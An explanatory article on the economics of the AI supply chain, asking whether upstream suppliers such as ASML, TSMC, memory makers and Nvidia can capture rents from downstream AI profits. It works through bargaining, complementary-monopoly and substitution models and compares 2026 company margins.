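# Can owners of upstream technology capture rents from downstream AI profits?

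## The supply chain behind AI and what economists mean by rent

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a long chain of suppliers. A chatbot runs on a trained model, the model runs on processors in a data centre, and a factory made those processors with machines that very few firms know how to build. The chain also needs data, electricity and land. Economists call the firms that supply inputs "upstream" and the firms that turn those inputs into something nearer the final product "downstream". If AI turns out to be very profitable, upstream owners may be able to claim part of the profit by raising their prices, leasing what they now sell, charging royalties by use, or asking for a percentage of their customers' revenue. How much they can claim depends on the input.

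That candidate is ASML, a Dutch company and the world's only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, as Hsiao noted in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026). These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that factories later cut into chips. The most advanced processors depend on them. ASML charges for each machine but takes no cut of what the chips go on to earn. Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (2026) gives a price of roughly €100 million to €120 million for early models and €170 million upwards for current ones, while rumours put the newer High-NA machines, which print finer detail, above €350 million. ASML also earns money from servicing and upgrades after the sale. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7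 billion quarter* (2026) reports that these brought in €3.29 billion of the company's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. These payments do not depend on what the chips earn either.

ASML's prices are too low to clear the market. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026), the company's planned supply will fall short of customers' demand in 2027 and 2028. When customers queue at the going price, some of them would have paid more. So ASML appears to be charging less than it could now, apart from any claim on the future profits of AI.

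### From the lithography machine to the application

ASML sells its machines to a handful of chipmakers, including TSMC of Taiwan (its largest customer), Samsung, Intel and SK Hynix. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. It sells those companies finished wafers and also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit.

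The memory comes from a separate branch of the supply chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the whole market for high-bandwidth memory, a fast type stacked beside the processor. They run their own factories and buy their own lithography machines, so the processor and the memory are combined only at packaging.

Processor designers come next. Nvidia, the largest, designs AI accelerators (processors built for the large volume of arithmetic AI requires), pays TSMC to make them, and sells them to cloud companies and large AI developers. The cloud companies put the accelerators in data centres and charge customers to use them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business, alongside younger firms called neoclouds that do little else. Their customers include model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large models and sell access to them by subscription or by the amount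 of text processed. At the downstream end, application companies use these models to build products such as coding assistants and customer-service agents, which they sell to businesses and the public.

Money moves up the chain, from customers to suppliers. A customer who subscribes to a coding assistant pays the application company, which pays a model developer, which pays a cloud company, and so on back to ASML. Adding up revenues along the chain therefore counts the same euro several times. A supplier's share is meaningful only when measured against final customers' spending or the combined profit of all stages.

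Some stages of the supply chain have far more firms than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which regulators use in merger cases. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The figures below are the ones Akimitsu had in July 2026, though most of them describe 2025. The last column and the index for accelerators are calculated from those figures.

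| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 92% (Taiwan, all firms) | no figure | no figure |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (largest firm) | at least 7,400 | 1.4 at most |
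| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (largest three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Model usage | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Applications are too varied to form one market, so a single share for them would mean little. Two rows in the table need care. The figure for chip fabrication comes from a 2021 report and describes a country, so TSMC's own share must be somewhat different. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many competing models. It covers one platform at one point in time and measures usage regardless of what users paid. Chinese models with freely downloadable weights accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. Since such models tend to be cheap, the market for paid AI is probably more concentrated than 1,150 suggests. Even if that number doubled, it would still be far below those for packaging or lithography.

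Concentration is weak evidence of power over price. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, points out that a firm may hold a large share because it is better than its rivals, and that its share depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu responds that buyers can't easily find a substitute for any of these stages. That seems right for EUV lithography, but less clearly so for accelerators, because a large customer can design its own.

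Several of the largest firms are also both buyers and sellers in the AI supply chain. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, divide the chain into computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. They find that the listed American giants have gone from operating in two of these layers on average in the early 2000s to three or four. When Alphabet's cloud business uses a chip that Alphabet designed, raising the chip's price only moves money within the company. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix have stayed specialised, so almost everything they get from AI has to come through the prices they charge other firms.

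ASML also holds shares in a model developer, Mistral AI. In its *Strategic report* for 2025, the company records an investment of €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral. A revaluation of part of that stake added €500 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026. ASML also uses Mistral's models in its own engineering, so it is upstream of Mistral in hardware and downstream of it in software. Because of loops like this, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network in which upstream and downstream are relative positions. The word "chain" is still adequate for tracing a payment from one firm to the next.

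The side inputs include data, which developers need to train models, and electricity and land, which data centres need. Developers get data from public sources, owners of private collections and firms such as Scale AI that pay people to label or write it. Data centres used 4.4 percent of the American electricity supply in 2023, and the projections Akimitsu cites for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. No single firm controls electricity in the way ASML controls EUV, and the shortage is of grid connections. A typical new American power plant waits about five years to join the grid, compared with less than two in 2008. Land is generally plentiful, but land that already has a large grid connection is scarce.

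### Rent, and income that resembles it

*Economic rent* is the part of a payment to an input's owner that exceeds the minimum needed to keep the input in supply. Suppose a field beside an electricity substation could earn its owner €2 million a year as a warehouse site, and a data-centre company pays €5 million a year for it. The owner would have accepted anything over €2 million, so €3 million of the payment is rent.

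Rent can arise because capacity is fixed for a time and demand exceeds it. Economists call this *scarcity rent*. Suppose competing memory factories together make 100,000 units a month at a cost of €300 each, including a normal return on the investment. Demand then jumps, and the price rises to €500, the level at which buyers want only 100,000 units. The factories collect €200 a unit, or €20 million a month, in scarcity rent. They don't need to collude or be large to earn it. When new factories open, the price falls back towards €300 and the rent disappears.

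*Monopoly rent* arises instead because a seller without rivals can gain by selling less. Suppose a machine costs €100 to make, again including a normal return, and factory space is plentiful. Buyers would take ten machines at €100, and each €10 increase in price loses one sale. At €150 the monopolist sells five machines and earns €250 above cost. It would earn only €240 by selling six at €140 or four at €160, so it charges €150 and leaves out five buyers who would have paid at least €100. This rent would shrink only if a rival or a substitute appeared, not if factory space were added.

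ASML's position has elements of both. No rival makes the machine, but ASML is trying to make more of them. In the October 2026 results interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that increasing capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and another 30 percent in 2028 would not be enough, and that the company was looking for ways to do more. A firm holding back output to support its price would be unlikely to say this, although even a monopolist expands when demand rises so fast.

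*Quasi-rent* is income that looks like rent once an investment is sunk, but without which nobody would have made the investment. For example, a company might spend €10 billion developing a machine, then build 100 of them for €80 million each and sell them for €180 million each. Because the development money is already spent, the company would keep selling at any price above €80 million, so the other €100 million per machine looks like rent. Over 100 machines, that comes to €10 billion, which covers the development cost but no interest. If the company had expected a price of €80 million, it would not have developed the machine. At a price of €200 million, the surplus would be €12 billion, of which at most €2 billion would be rent in the strict sense.

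This is why a high margin doesn't prove that a supplier is collecting rent. ASML's gross margin, the part of sales left after production costs, was 52.8 percent in 2025. Production costs exclude research, on which ASML spent €4.7 billion that year, about 14 percent of sales. Much of the relevant spending also happened long ago. ASML's *Our business strategy* dates the start of its EUV work to about 25 years ago. The light source in the first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt. Customers could begin volume production only when it reached 250 watts, in 2018, so ASML waited many years for revenue from that work.

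A risky project must also earn more when it succeeds to make up for the chance of failure. ASML says many people doubted that an industrial EUV source would ever work. If the imaginary company above had given its €10 billion project an even chance of failing completely, it would have needed €20 billion from success to break even on average. A surplus of €12 billion would have covered the project's cost but not justified the risk. Looking only at projects that succeeded therefore overstates rent.

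Profits and margins in a good year can be misleading because of the business cycle. A memory maker that loses €2 billion in each of two slack years and earns €6 billion in the third has an average annual profit of under €0.7 billion. At the start of 2026, ASML expected a gross margin of 51 to 53 percent for the year, and by October it expected about 56 percent. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, credited higher volume, which spreads fixed costs over more machines, along with the mix of products and the sale of upgrades. Newly negotiated prices had played almost no part. The income from upgrades may include some scarcity rent, though, since customers who can't get new machines will pay well to speed up old ones.

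These arguments may not cover all of ASML's income. ASML committed to EUV long before anyone could have counted on today's demand for AI processors, and the return it hoped for then was enough to get the machine built. Income beyond that return was not needed to prompt the original investment, so it looks more like rent than quasi-rent. The remaining defence of this income is that it supports future investment. Investors may accept long, uncertain projects partly because a few pay off far more than expected, and ASML also has to pay for the extra factory space it now wants.

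### Price, proportion and share

Discussions of chokepoints in the AI supply chain tend to conflate three questions, even though answering yes to one does not answer the others. The questions are whether a supplier can raise its price, whether it can charge in proportion to downstream profit, and whether its share of the total will grow.

ASML can evidently raise its price. Dassen told investors in July 2026 that the company had more flexibility on pricing than in the past, and Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the plan had angered TSMC. By October, Dassen said, ASML had completed the talks with its key customers. The effect will begin in 2027 and be complete only in 2028, because existing orders have an agreed value. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, calls such increases rare for the company. Hsiao places this one within a wider round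 of repricing in 2026 that also included foundry work, memory and packaging, with the costs ultimately falling on Nvidia, Apple and other buyers of advanced chips. How large an increase a supplier can push through depends on bargaining, and above all on what each side could do without the other.

ASML describes its pricing as value-based, but it mostly measures value in wafers per hour rather than downstream profit. When its main EUV model went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, there was "a commensurate increase in the sales price", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* on the 2025 results. Prices reported by Tom's Hardware roughly fit this, rising by 40 percent or more while throughput rose by 30 to 40 percent. Dassen has suggested also charging for sharper imaging and more exact alignment, which are still properties of the machine. If intense demand from AI companies doubles the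 value of the processors on a wafer, a price tied to throughput doesn't change, and the gain goes to somebody further down the chain. To charge in proportion to downstream profit, a supplier needs a different sort of contract, such as a royalty or a revenue share, and a way to check what its customers earn, but ASML is several transactions away from any company that sells AI.

Finally, a supplier's share of total spending can fall even when it raises its price. Suppose a supplier sells €10 billion of equipment a year into an AI industry whose customers spend €100 billion. If it doubles its price and sells the same quantity, its revenue rises to €20 billion, but if customers' spending has meanwhile grown to €400 billion, its share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. If instead its price and sales stay the same while competition among model developers cuts what customers pay to €50 billion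 for the same volume of service, its share rises to 20 percent. ASML expects its sales to grow by about 36 percent in 2026, nearly all of it from volume and product mix, but whether its share rises depends on how fast everyone else's income grows.

An input's share of its customer's costs also matters. Akimitsu uses a standard result: if an input makes up a fraction θ of the cost of a product, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ percent. An input that accounts for 2 percent of the cost can double in price and raise the total by only 2 percent. The customer may barely object, which helps the supplier, but the supplier still receives less than 4 percent of the new total. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is the extreme case. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, which gives it even tighter control than TSMC has over packaging. When China banned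 exports to the United States in 2024, the price outside China rose sharply, but gallium remained a negligible part of the cost of a chip. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, since no plausible price for it would raise the cost of AI much, and by the same arithmetic no plausible price would give its producers much of the profit.

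## What decides how much a supplier can keep

When ASML negotiated its price increase in 2026, no rival's price could serve as a guide, and its main customers were few and large enough to bargain rather than accept whatever it asked. Economists treat such a deal as a bargaining problem, in which two parties can create value by dealing with each other but must agree on how to divide it.

### Bargaining between one supplier and one buyer

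The usual starting point is Nash's bargaining solution. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes that both bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences and have equal skill. It also assumes that they leave no joint gain unclaimed, that a symmetrical situation gives them a symmetrical result, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome. Only the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal satisfies these assumptions. If they can pay each other in money, each gains the same amount.

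Later economists added a weight, β, for unequal bargaining strength. It runs from 0 to 1, and Nash's own case is β = 0.5. The supplier then gets:

supplier's payoff = its outside option + β × (total value − both outside options)

For example, a deal between a chip supplier and a cloud company might create €100 million of value. Without it, the supplier could earn €10 million by selling the chips to someone else, and the cloud company could make €60 million with the next-best chip, after paying for it. The deal therefore adds €30 million to what the two could get separately. If the supplier gets half of that (β = 0.5), it receives 10 + 15 = €25 million. If the cloud company had no alternative, the deal would add €90 million and the supplier would receive 10 + 45 = €55 million.

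The rival chip matters more here than how hard the supplier bargains. Even with β = 1, a supplier whose customer has the €60 million alternative gets only €40 million. Other customers help the supplier just as a rival chip helps the buyer. If another customer would pay €40 million for the chips and the cloud company has no alternative, the supplier's payoff rises from €55 million to €70 million.

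The formula also shows why an AI boom need not raise a supplier's share. If the value of the deal doubles to €200 million while the next-best chip is still worth €60 million to the buyer, the supplier's payoff rises from €25 million to €75 million, and its share from 25 to 37.5 percent. But the boom probably makes the rival chip more valuable too. If its value also doubles, to €120 million, the supplier gets €45 million, or 22.5 percent.

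There is some dispute about how to treat the alternative. In models where the two sides exchange offers over time, an option that a party can take only by walking away sets the minimum that party will accept. If equal bargainers would otherwise split the €100 million evenly, a buyer with an option worth €60 million gets €60 million and the supplier keeps €40 million. An option worth €30 million has no effect, because the buyer would get €50 million by staying and its threat to leave isn't credible. Nash's formula fits better when the buyer can keep using the rival chip during the talks. A customer can't use its own half-finished chip design that way, so the design may give it much less leverage than the formula suggests.

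### Several suppliers, each indispensable

An AI service needs lithography, memory, packaging and processors together, so each supplier's price depends partly on what the others charge. The French economist Augustin Cournot worked out this problem in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined that one person owned all the copper and another all the zinc, and that the metals were used only to make brass.

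Suppose n monopolists each own one indispensable input and have no production costs. Customers buy Q = 100 − P units of the final product, where P is the sum of the n input prices. A supplier charging p earns p × (100 − P). If it raises its price by €1, it gains €1 on each of the Q units it still sells but loses one sale, worth p. It stops raising its price when the gain equals the loss, at p = Q = 100 − P. All the suppliers face the same condition, so they charge the same price and P = np. Therefore p = 100 − np, which gives p = 100/(n + 1).

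| Separate monopolists | Price each charges | Final price | Units sold | Profit of each | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 |

Joint profit falls because each supplier ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price. A single owner of all the inputs would count those losses and charge less. Cournot concluded that when monopolists who sell complements combine, both they and their customers gain, whereas customers lose when producers of the same product combine. When the inputs are patents, the problem of separate pricing is called royalty stacking, and mobile phones are the usual example.

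The split is equal however much copper or zinc goes into the brass, and it remains equal if each metal has a constant cost per unit. So in this model a supplier's share depends on how many other monopolists there are, not on how impressive or expensive its own input is. With four monopolists in the supply chain, each earns 400. If one of them lost its monopoly to competitors, the other three would each earn 625. ASML would therefore have reason to welcome more competition in packaging or memory, even if it sold no machines to the new entrants.

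A shortage of capacity can leave this division unsettled. Suppose one of two suppliers can make only 20 units, fewer than the 33.3 in the table. The final price must rise to 80 to bring demand down to 20. Any division of that 80 is stable so long as each supplier gets at least 20 per unit, so either one might earn anything from 400 to 1,200. Cournot found this range of possible prices but dismissed it as the product of an abstract hypothesis, arguing that actual prices are always determinate. Presumably bargaining determines them. If so, the present shortage of AI hardware may have left more of the division to negotiation than usual.

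### Margins added one after another

Cournot's suppliers all set their prices at once, but firms in a supply chain usually set them in sequence. ASML agrees the price of a machine long before anyone sets the price of a chatbot subscription. When successive firms with market power each add a margin, economists call the result double marginalisation, and they commonly credit the idea to a 1950 article by Joseph Spengler. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, objects that Spengler's treatment was informal and that Cournot had the essential result more than a century earlier.

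The order of moves does change how much each firm earns. Suppose that, with the demand curve above, an upstream monopolist charges w per unit to a downstream monopolist with no other costs. The downstream firm earns the most by setting a final price halfway between w and 100, at which it sells (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the upstream firm sets w = 50. The final price is 75, sales are 25, and the upstream firm earns 1,250 while the downstream firm earns 625. Each would have earned 1,111 if they had set prices at the same time, so committing first gives the upstream firm a larger share of a smaller total profit.

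Long chains do even worse. When four monopolists in a chain set prices one after another, the final price is 93.75 and their joint profit is 586, compared with a joint profit of 1,600 when four suppliers set prices at the same time. Linnemer shows that sequential pricing normally leads to a higher final price than simultaneous pricing, but it can lead to a lower one when demand is very convex, which roughly means that some customers keep buying even at high prices.

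Much of the loss comes from charging by the unit. The upstream firm could instead supply its input at cost, here zero, and charge a fixed fee. The downstream firm would then charge customers 50 rather than 75 and earn 2,500 before the fee. A fee of 1,700 would leave it 800, so both firms would be better off than before. A merger would also lower the price to 50.

Two pieces of theory suggest that the damage may be smaller than these examples imply. In Spulber's model, suppliers of complementary inputs state how much they are willing to supply, then negotiate contracts with competing producers. The suppliers all offer the quantity that is best for everyone jointly, and the inputs together cost less than a monopolist would charge for them as a bundle. Large AI hardware deals are negotiated one by one, so this model arguably fits them better than one with posted prices. Bryan and Hovenkamp argue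 in *Profitable Double Marginalization* that uncoordinated margins can even raise joint profit in many competitive settings. When several groups of firms compete for the same customers, stacked margins can commit each group to a high price that it could not otherwise sustain.

### One monopoly profit, with exceptions

If a single supplier controls an indispensable input and everyone downstream competes, it can take the whole monopoly profit through its price alone. For example, if the downstream firms have other costs of €20 a unit and sell at cost, and the supplier charges €40, the final price is €60. Customers buy 40 units at that price, and the supplier earns €1,600. If it bought all the downstream firms, it would choose the same final price and earn the same profit. Chicago School economists used this "single monopoly profit" argument against the idea that a monopolist could earn a second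 profit by extending its monopoly to another stage of production.

For upstream owners in AI, the argument implies that they need neither a royalty nor a stake in their customers so long as competition downstream is fierce. It has several exceptions, however:

- Downstream firms may have market power of their own, in which case both sides add a margin and a merger or a better contract creates new profit.
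- Buyers may be able to use less of the input. A high price per unit then pushes them into a costly mix of inputs, and the supplier cannot collect what they waste.
- Something may hold the supplier's price down, such as regulation, orders already agreed or fear of alienating customers. A stake downstream then brings in money that the price does not. ASML, which appears to charge less than its customers would pay, may be in this position.
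- A rival may find entry harder if it has to enter two stages at once, so owning the downstream stage can protect future profit even when it adds nothing today.
- The supplier may be unable to promise restraint.

A supplier can have a complete monopoly and still fail to collect the monopoly profit, unless it can sign exclusive contracts or merge with a customer. On the earlier demand curve with no other costs, the most profitable quantity is 50 units at a price of €50. The supplier could collect the full profit by selling 25 units to each of two rival buyers and charging each buyer €1,250. But once the first buyer has paid, the supplier and the second buyer can gain by secretly raising the second order to 37.5 units. The final price then falls to €37.50, so the second buyer's units bring in €1,406 instead of €1,250, while the first buyer's bring in only €938. A buyer that expects this won't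 pay €1,250.

Not every kind of downstream competition benefits the supplier. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer of a general AI model and two firms that pay to fine-tune it, training it further on their own data for a specialised market such as law. The developer charges for the fine-tuning and then for each use of the finished model. Policies that make the two firms compete harder on quality raise the developer's profit and lower theirs. Policies that promote price competition can do the opposite, because thinner margins give the firms less reason to pay for fine-tuning. Cheaper computing raises the developer's profit but may reduce the firms' profits. These results come from an economic model, not from data.

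### Scarcity and substitution

A supplier can gain share without a monopoly if the supply of its input grows more slowly than that of the inputs used with it. How much it gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another. If σ = 0.5, a 10 percent rise in an input's relative price leads buyers to use about 5 percent less of it relative to other inputs.

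The standard way to calculate the effect is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For a scarce input A and a bundle of other inputs B, output is:

Y = [φA^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−φ)B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here φ is a weight between 0 and 1. Under competition each input earns what its last unit adds to output, and the two incomes stand in the ratio:

income of A ÷ income of B = φ/(1−φ) × (A/B)^((σ−1)/σ)

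With one unit of each input and φ = 0.2, A earns 20 percent of income, and the ratio of A's income to B's is 0.25. If the supply of B then grows tenfold and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio also rises tenfold, to 2.5. A's share becomes 2.5/3.5, or about 71 percent. B's owners supply ten times as much but earn only 28 percent more in total, and A's price relative to B's rises a hundredfold.

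| Elasticity σ | Output (was 1) | A's share (was 20%) | A's income (was 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.57 | 71% | 2.55 |
| 0.8 | 5.61 | 31% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 20% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 7.45 | 7% | 0.55 |

When σ exceeds 1, the abundant inputs largely replace the scarce one, and its share of income shrinks. Its owners still earn more because output has grown so much. In the 1930s, John Hicks stated the general rule in *Distribution and Economic Progress* that more of an input raises that input's share only if σ is above 1. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to what would happen to wages if AI made machine labour abundant.

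The 71 percent share holds only while the supply of A stays fixed. If A's owners double their output while σ = 0.5, their share falls from 71 to 56 percent and their price falls by about 40 percent, but their total income rises from 2.55 to 3.09. They would gain only if the expansion cost less than that 0.54 increase. Some of the lost rent goes to other suppliers. In Cournot's analysis of inputs produced under competition, raising the output limit on the scarce input lowers its price and raises the price of the input used with it. If lithography were no longer scarce but memory still was, memory makers would collect part of what lithography suppliers had earned.

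σ can also change over time. Hicks listed three ways substitution happens. Customers can buy more of the products that need little of the expensive input. Firms can adopt methods they already knew but that were unprofitable at the old prices. And a high price encourages people to invent ways of using less. The last two usually take time, so an elasticity of 0.5 over two years may be well above 1 over ten. A calculation like the one above is therefore more reliable for a sudden shortage than for the distant future, when the largest AI profits are expected.

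### The advantage of being a small cost

When an input is a small part of a product's cost, as gallium is, its supplier can earn only a limited amount but can raise its price more easily. Alfred Marshall gave the classic account in *Principles of Economics*, where he asked what would happen to plasterers' pay if a strike or other disturbance made them scarce. Builders could pay them at most the price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it.

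Say a house sells for £1,000, of which plastering takes £50. With fewer houses built, buyers bid the price up to £1,040. Bricklayers and carpenters, short of work, accept less, and the other costs fall from £950 to £930. That leaves £110 for the plasterers, so their pay can more than double while the price of a house rises 4 percent. Marshall gave four conditions for such a jump:

- The input is essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price.
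- Demand for the final product is inelastic, so customers pay more rather than go without.
- The input is a small part of total cost.
- The suppliers of the other inputs accept much lower prices when output falls.

Hicks later found that the condition about small cost does not always hold. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give his formula for the case in which the other inputs are available at a fixed price:

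λ = σ + θ(η − σ)

λ is the percentage by which sales of the input fall when its price rises 1 percent, θ is its share of cost, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the final product. With η = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, a 10 percent price rise costs a supplier about 2.3 percent of its sales if its input is 2 percent of cost, and 8.5 percent of its sales if the input is half of cost. Being small helps. Now swap the elasticities, so that η = 0.2 and σ = 1.5. The small supplier loses almost 15 percent and the large one still 8.5 percent. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, puts the dividing line where η equals σ. A small input is safe from its customers' customers, who hardly notice its price, but it has no protection from engineers who can design it out.

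EUV machines are probably on Marshall's side of that line. Accelerators are a harder case, partly because they account for much of the cost of computing.

The protection also weakens as the supplier raises its price. Hicks treated the cost share as fixed, but Chirinko and Mallick point out that it changes with the price whenever σ differs from 1. With σ = 0.2, an input whose price rises tenfold relative to the final product goes from 2 percent of cost to almost 13 percent, which gives customers a strong reason to look for alternatives.

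### Sunk investment and renegotiation

A contract settles the price only while both sides keep to it. A data-centre company may have several suppliers to choose from before anyone builds, but may depend on one afterwards. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how firms protect their agreements, called this change the "fundamental transformation". It leads to what economists call hold-up.

For example, a company could spend €60 million on a site designed around one supplier's equipment. The site would bring in €100 million with the equipment and €15 million without it. The supplier could get €10 million for the equipment elsewhere. They agree on a price of €30 million, which would leave the company a profit of €10 million. Once the site is built, the supplier asks for more. The company has spent its €60 million and would get only €15 million by refusing. By Nash's formula, the supplier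 receives the €10 million it could get elsewhere plus half of the €75 million the two sides gain by agreeing, or €47.5 million. The company keeps €52.5 million, less than it spent. If it expects this, it won't build, and both lose a project worth €30 million more than it costs.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, call the exposed income an appropriable quasi-rent. At the agreed price the site yields €70 million, against €15 million in its next-best use, so €55 million is open to capture. They discuss long-term contracts, joint ownership and merger as ways to protect it. In arguing for merger, they assume that the costs of contracting rise faster than those of common ownership as assets become more specialised.

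Hold-up can also hurt the supplier. A memory maker that builds a factory to one customer's specification has sunk its money too, and the customer can then press for a lower price. The side with less tied up in the relationship has the advantage. A supplier is much less exposed if its factory can serve many customers, or if the customer promises to pay for a set amount of capacity whether or not it uses it.

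Merger also has drawbacks. Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* starts from the fact that no contract can list every decision that may arise, so whoever owns an asset decides what the contract leaves open. If a chipmaker bought its equipment supplier, the supplier could no longer hold it up, but the supplier's managers would lose control over their own work and some of the reward for improving it. By this reasoning, one firm should buy another only when the purchase raises the productivity of its own managers more than it lowers that of the acquired firm's managers. This gives a very inventive supplier a reason to stay independent, even where its customers would feel safer owning it.

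### When a supplier's share should grow

Few suppliers will meet all the conditions below. The first matters most because a good enough alternative limits what a supplier can gain from meeting the others.

| Condition | What would indicate it |
|---|---|
| The input's value to buyers rises faster than that of the next-best alternative | Rival products fall further behind in cost for the same AI output |
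| Other customers are waiting | The supplier can resell a cancelled order at the same price or higher |
| Few other stages have market power | New firms enter the other bottlenecks and margins there fall |
| The input grows more slowly than the inputs used with it, and σ is below 1 | Its delivery times lengthen while customers leave other equipment idle |
| The input is a small part of cost, and η exceeds σ | Buyers accept higher prices without redesigning their products |
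| Customers have sunk more in the relationship than the supplier has | Switching would mean rebuilding sites or rewriting software |
| The supplier can raise its income without cutting sales | Contracts use fixed fees or negotiated volumes |

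## Who earns the profits now, from lithography machines to AI models

A supplier that meets most of these conditions should have a gross margin that stays high or rises as its customers' business grows. Nvidia comes closest. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, or about $87 billion of gross profit. That gross profit was more than the combined revenue of ASML, TSMC and Anthropic in the quarter to September.

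The table compares the four companies. ASML's revenue and gross margin come from Nordqvist, and TSMC's figures from 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Anthropic reported its revenue and operating loss in a securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Operating margin is the share of sales left after production, research and overhead costs. ASML's is an estimate based on the costs it forecast on its July results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The table omits memory makers because the evidence on them, which comes later, concerns prices.

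| Company | Sells | Quarter to | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | September 2026 | €11.7bn (about $13.4bn) | 57.5% | about 44% |
| TSMC | Chip fabrication and packaging | September 2026 | $46.7bn | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Nvidia | AI processors and systems | October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Anthropic | AI models | September 2026 | $17.0bn | over 70% on running models (outside estimate, May 2026) | −3.3% |

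These revenues overlap. TSMC and ASML also earn a good deal from phones and other products that have little to do with AI. Much of what Nvidia sells in a quarter goes into data centres that will earn income over several years, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by the labs' revenue would not give Nvidia's share of AI spending.

Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than Nvidia's or TSMC's, but Nvidia is adding more revenue than Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion, while Nvidia's roughly doubled and TSMC's grew 41 percent in dollar terms. Over that year, Nvidia added almost $59 billion of quarterly revenue and Anthropic added less than $16 billion.

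A change in margin from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a change in bargaining power. TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter because it was shipping more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Demand had not weakened. Revenue rose 16 percent from the $40.2 billion that TSMC (2026) reported for the second quarter, and the company forecast $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026).

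### The case that profit moved to the labs

In May 2026, Nishball, Patel and Cheang argued in *AI Value Capture* that infrastructure companies took all the value from AI between 2023 and 2025, and that the labs were now taking it. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data and forecasts on the chip and AI industries. Their main evidence is Anthropic, whose annualised revenue they put at $9 billion at the start of the year and over $44 billion by May. They estimate that its gross margin on inference (running a trained model to answer requests) rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent over the same months.

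That change in margin means the cost of earning each dollar of revenue fell from 62 cents to 30. This happened even though Anthropic had cut the price of Opus, its most capable widely sold model at the time, by two-thirds in November 2025. Customers moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which kept the average price up. The cost of producing a token, one of the short pieces of text that models read and write, also fell sharply.

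Most of the fall in cost came from hardware and software that the labs paid little more for. Nishball and colleagues find that, with the best software, each processor in Nvidia's GB300 system produces about 17 times as many tokens as the older H100 and costs about 70 percent more to own and run. Each token therefore costs about a tenth as much. A newer number format, which the H100 does not support, widens the gap in output to 32 times. Software improvements alone raised output about fourteenfold on one type of Nvidia chip.

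Nvidia could have charged more for its next system, Vera Rubin. The system more than doubles performance per watt, yet SemiAnalysis expected the capital cost per watt to rise only 2 percent, from $37.40 to $38.10, so buyers would get each unit of computing for about half the previous price. TSMC had also barely changed its prices, although Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its 3-nanometre production to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. They call this a strategic error. Memory prices, by contrast, had risen sixfold in a year, and the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40 percent since October 2025.

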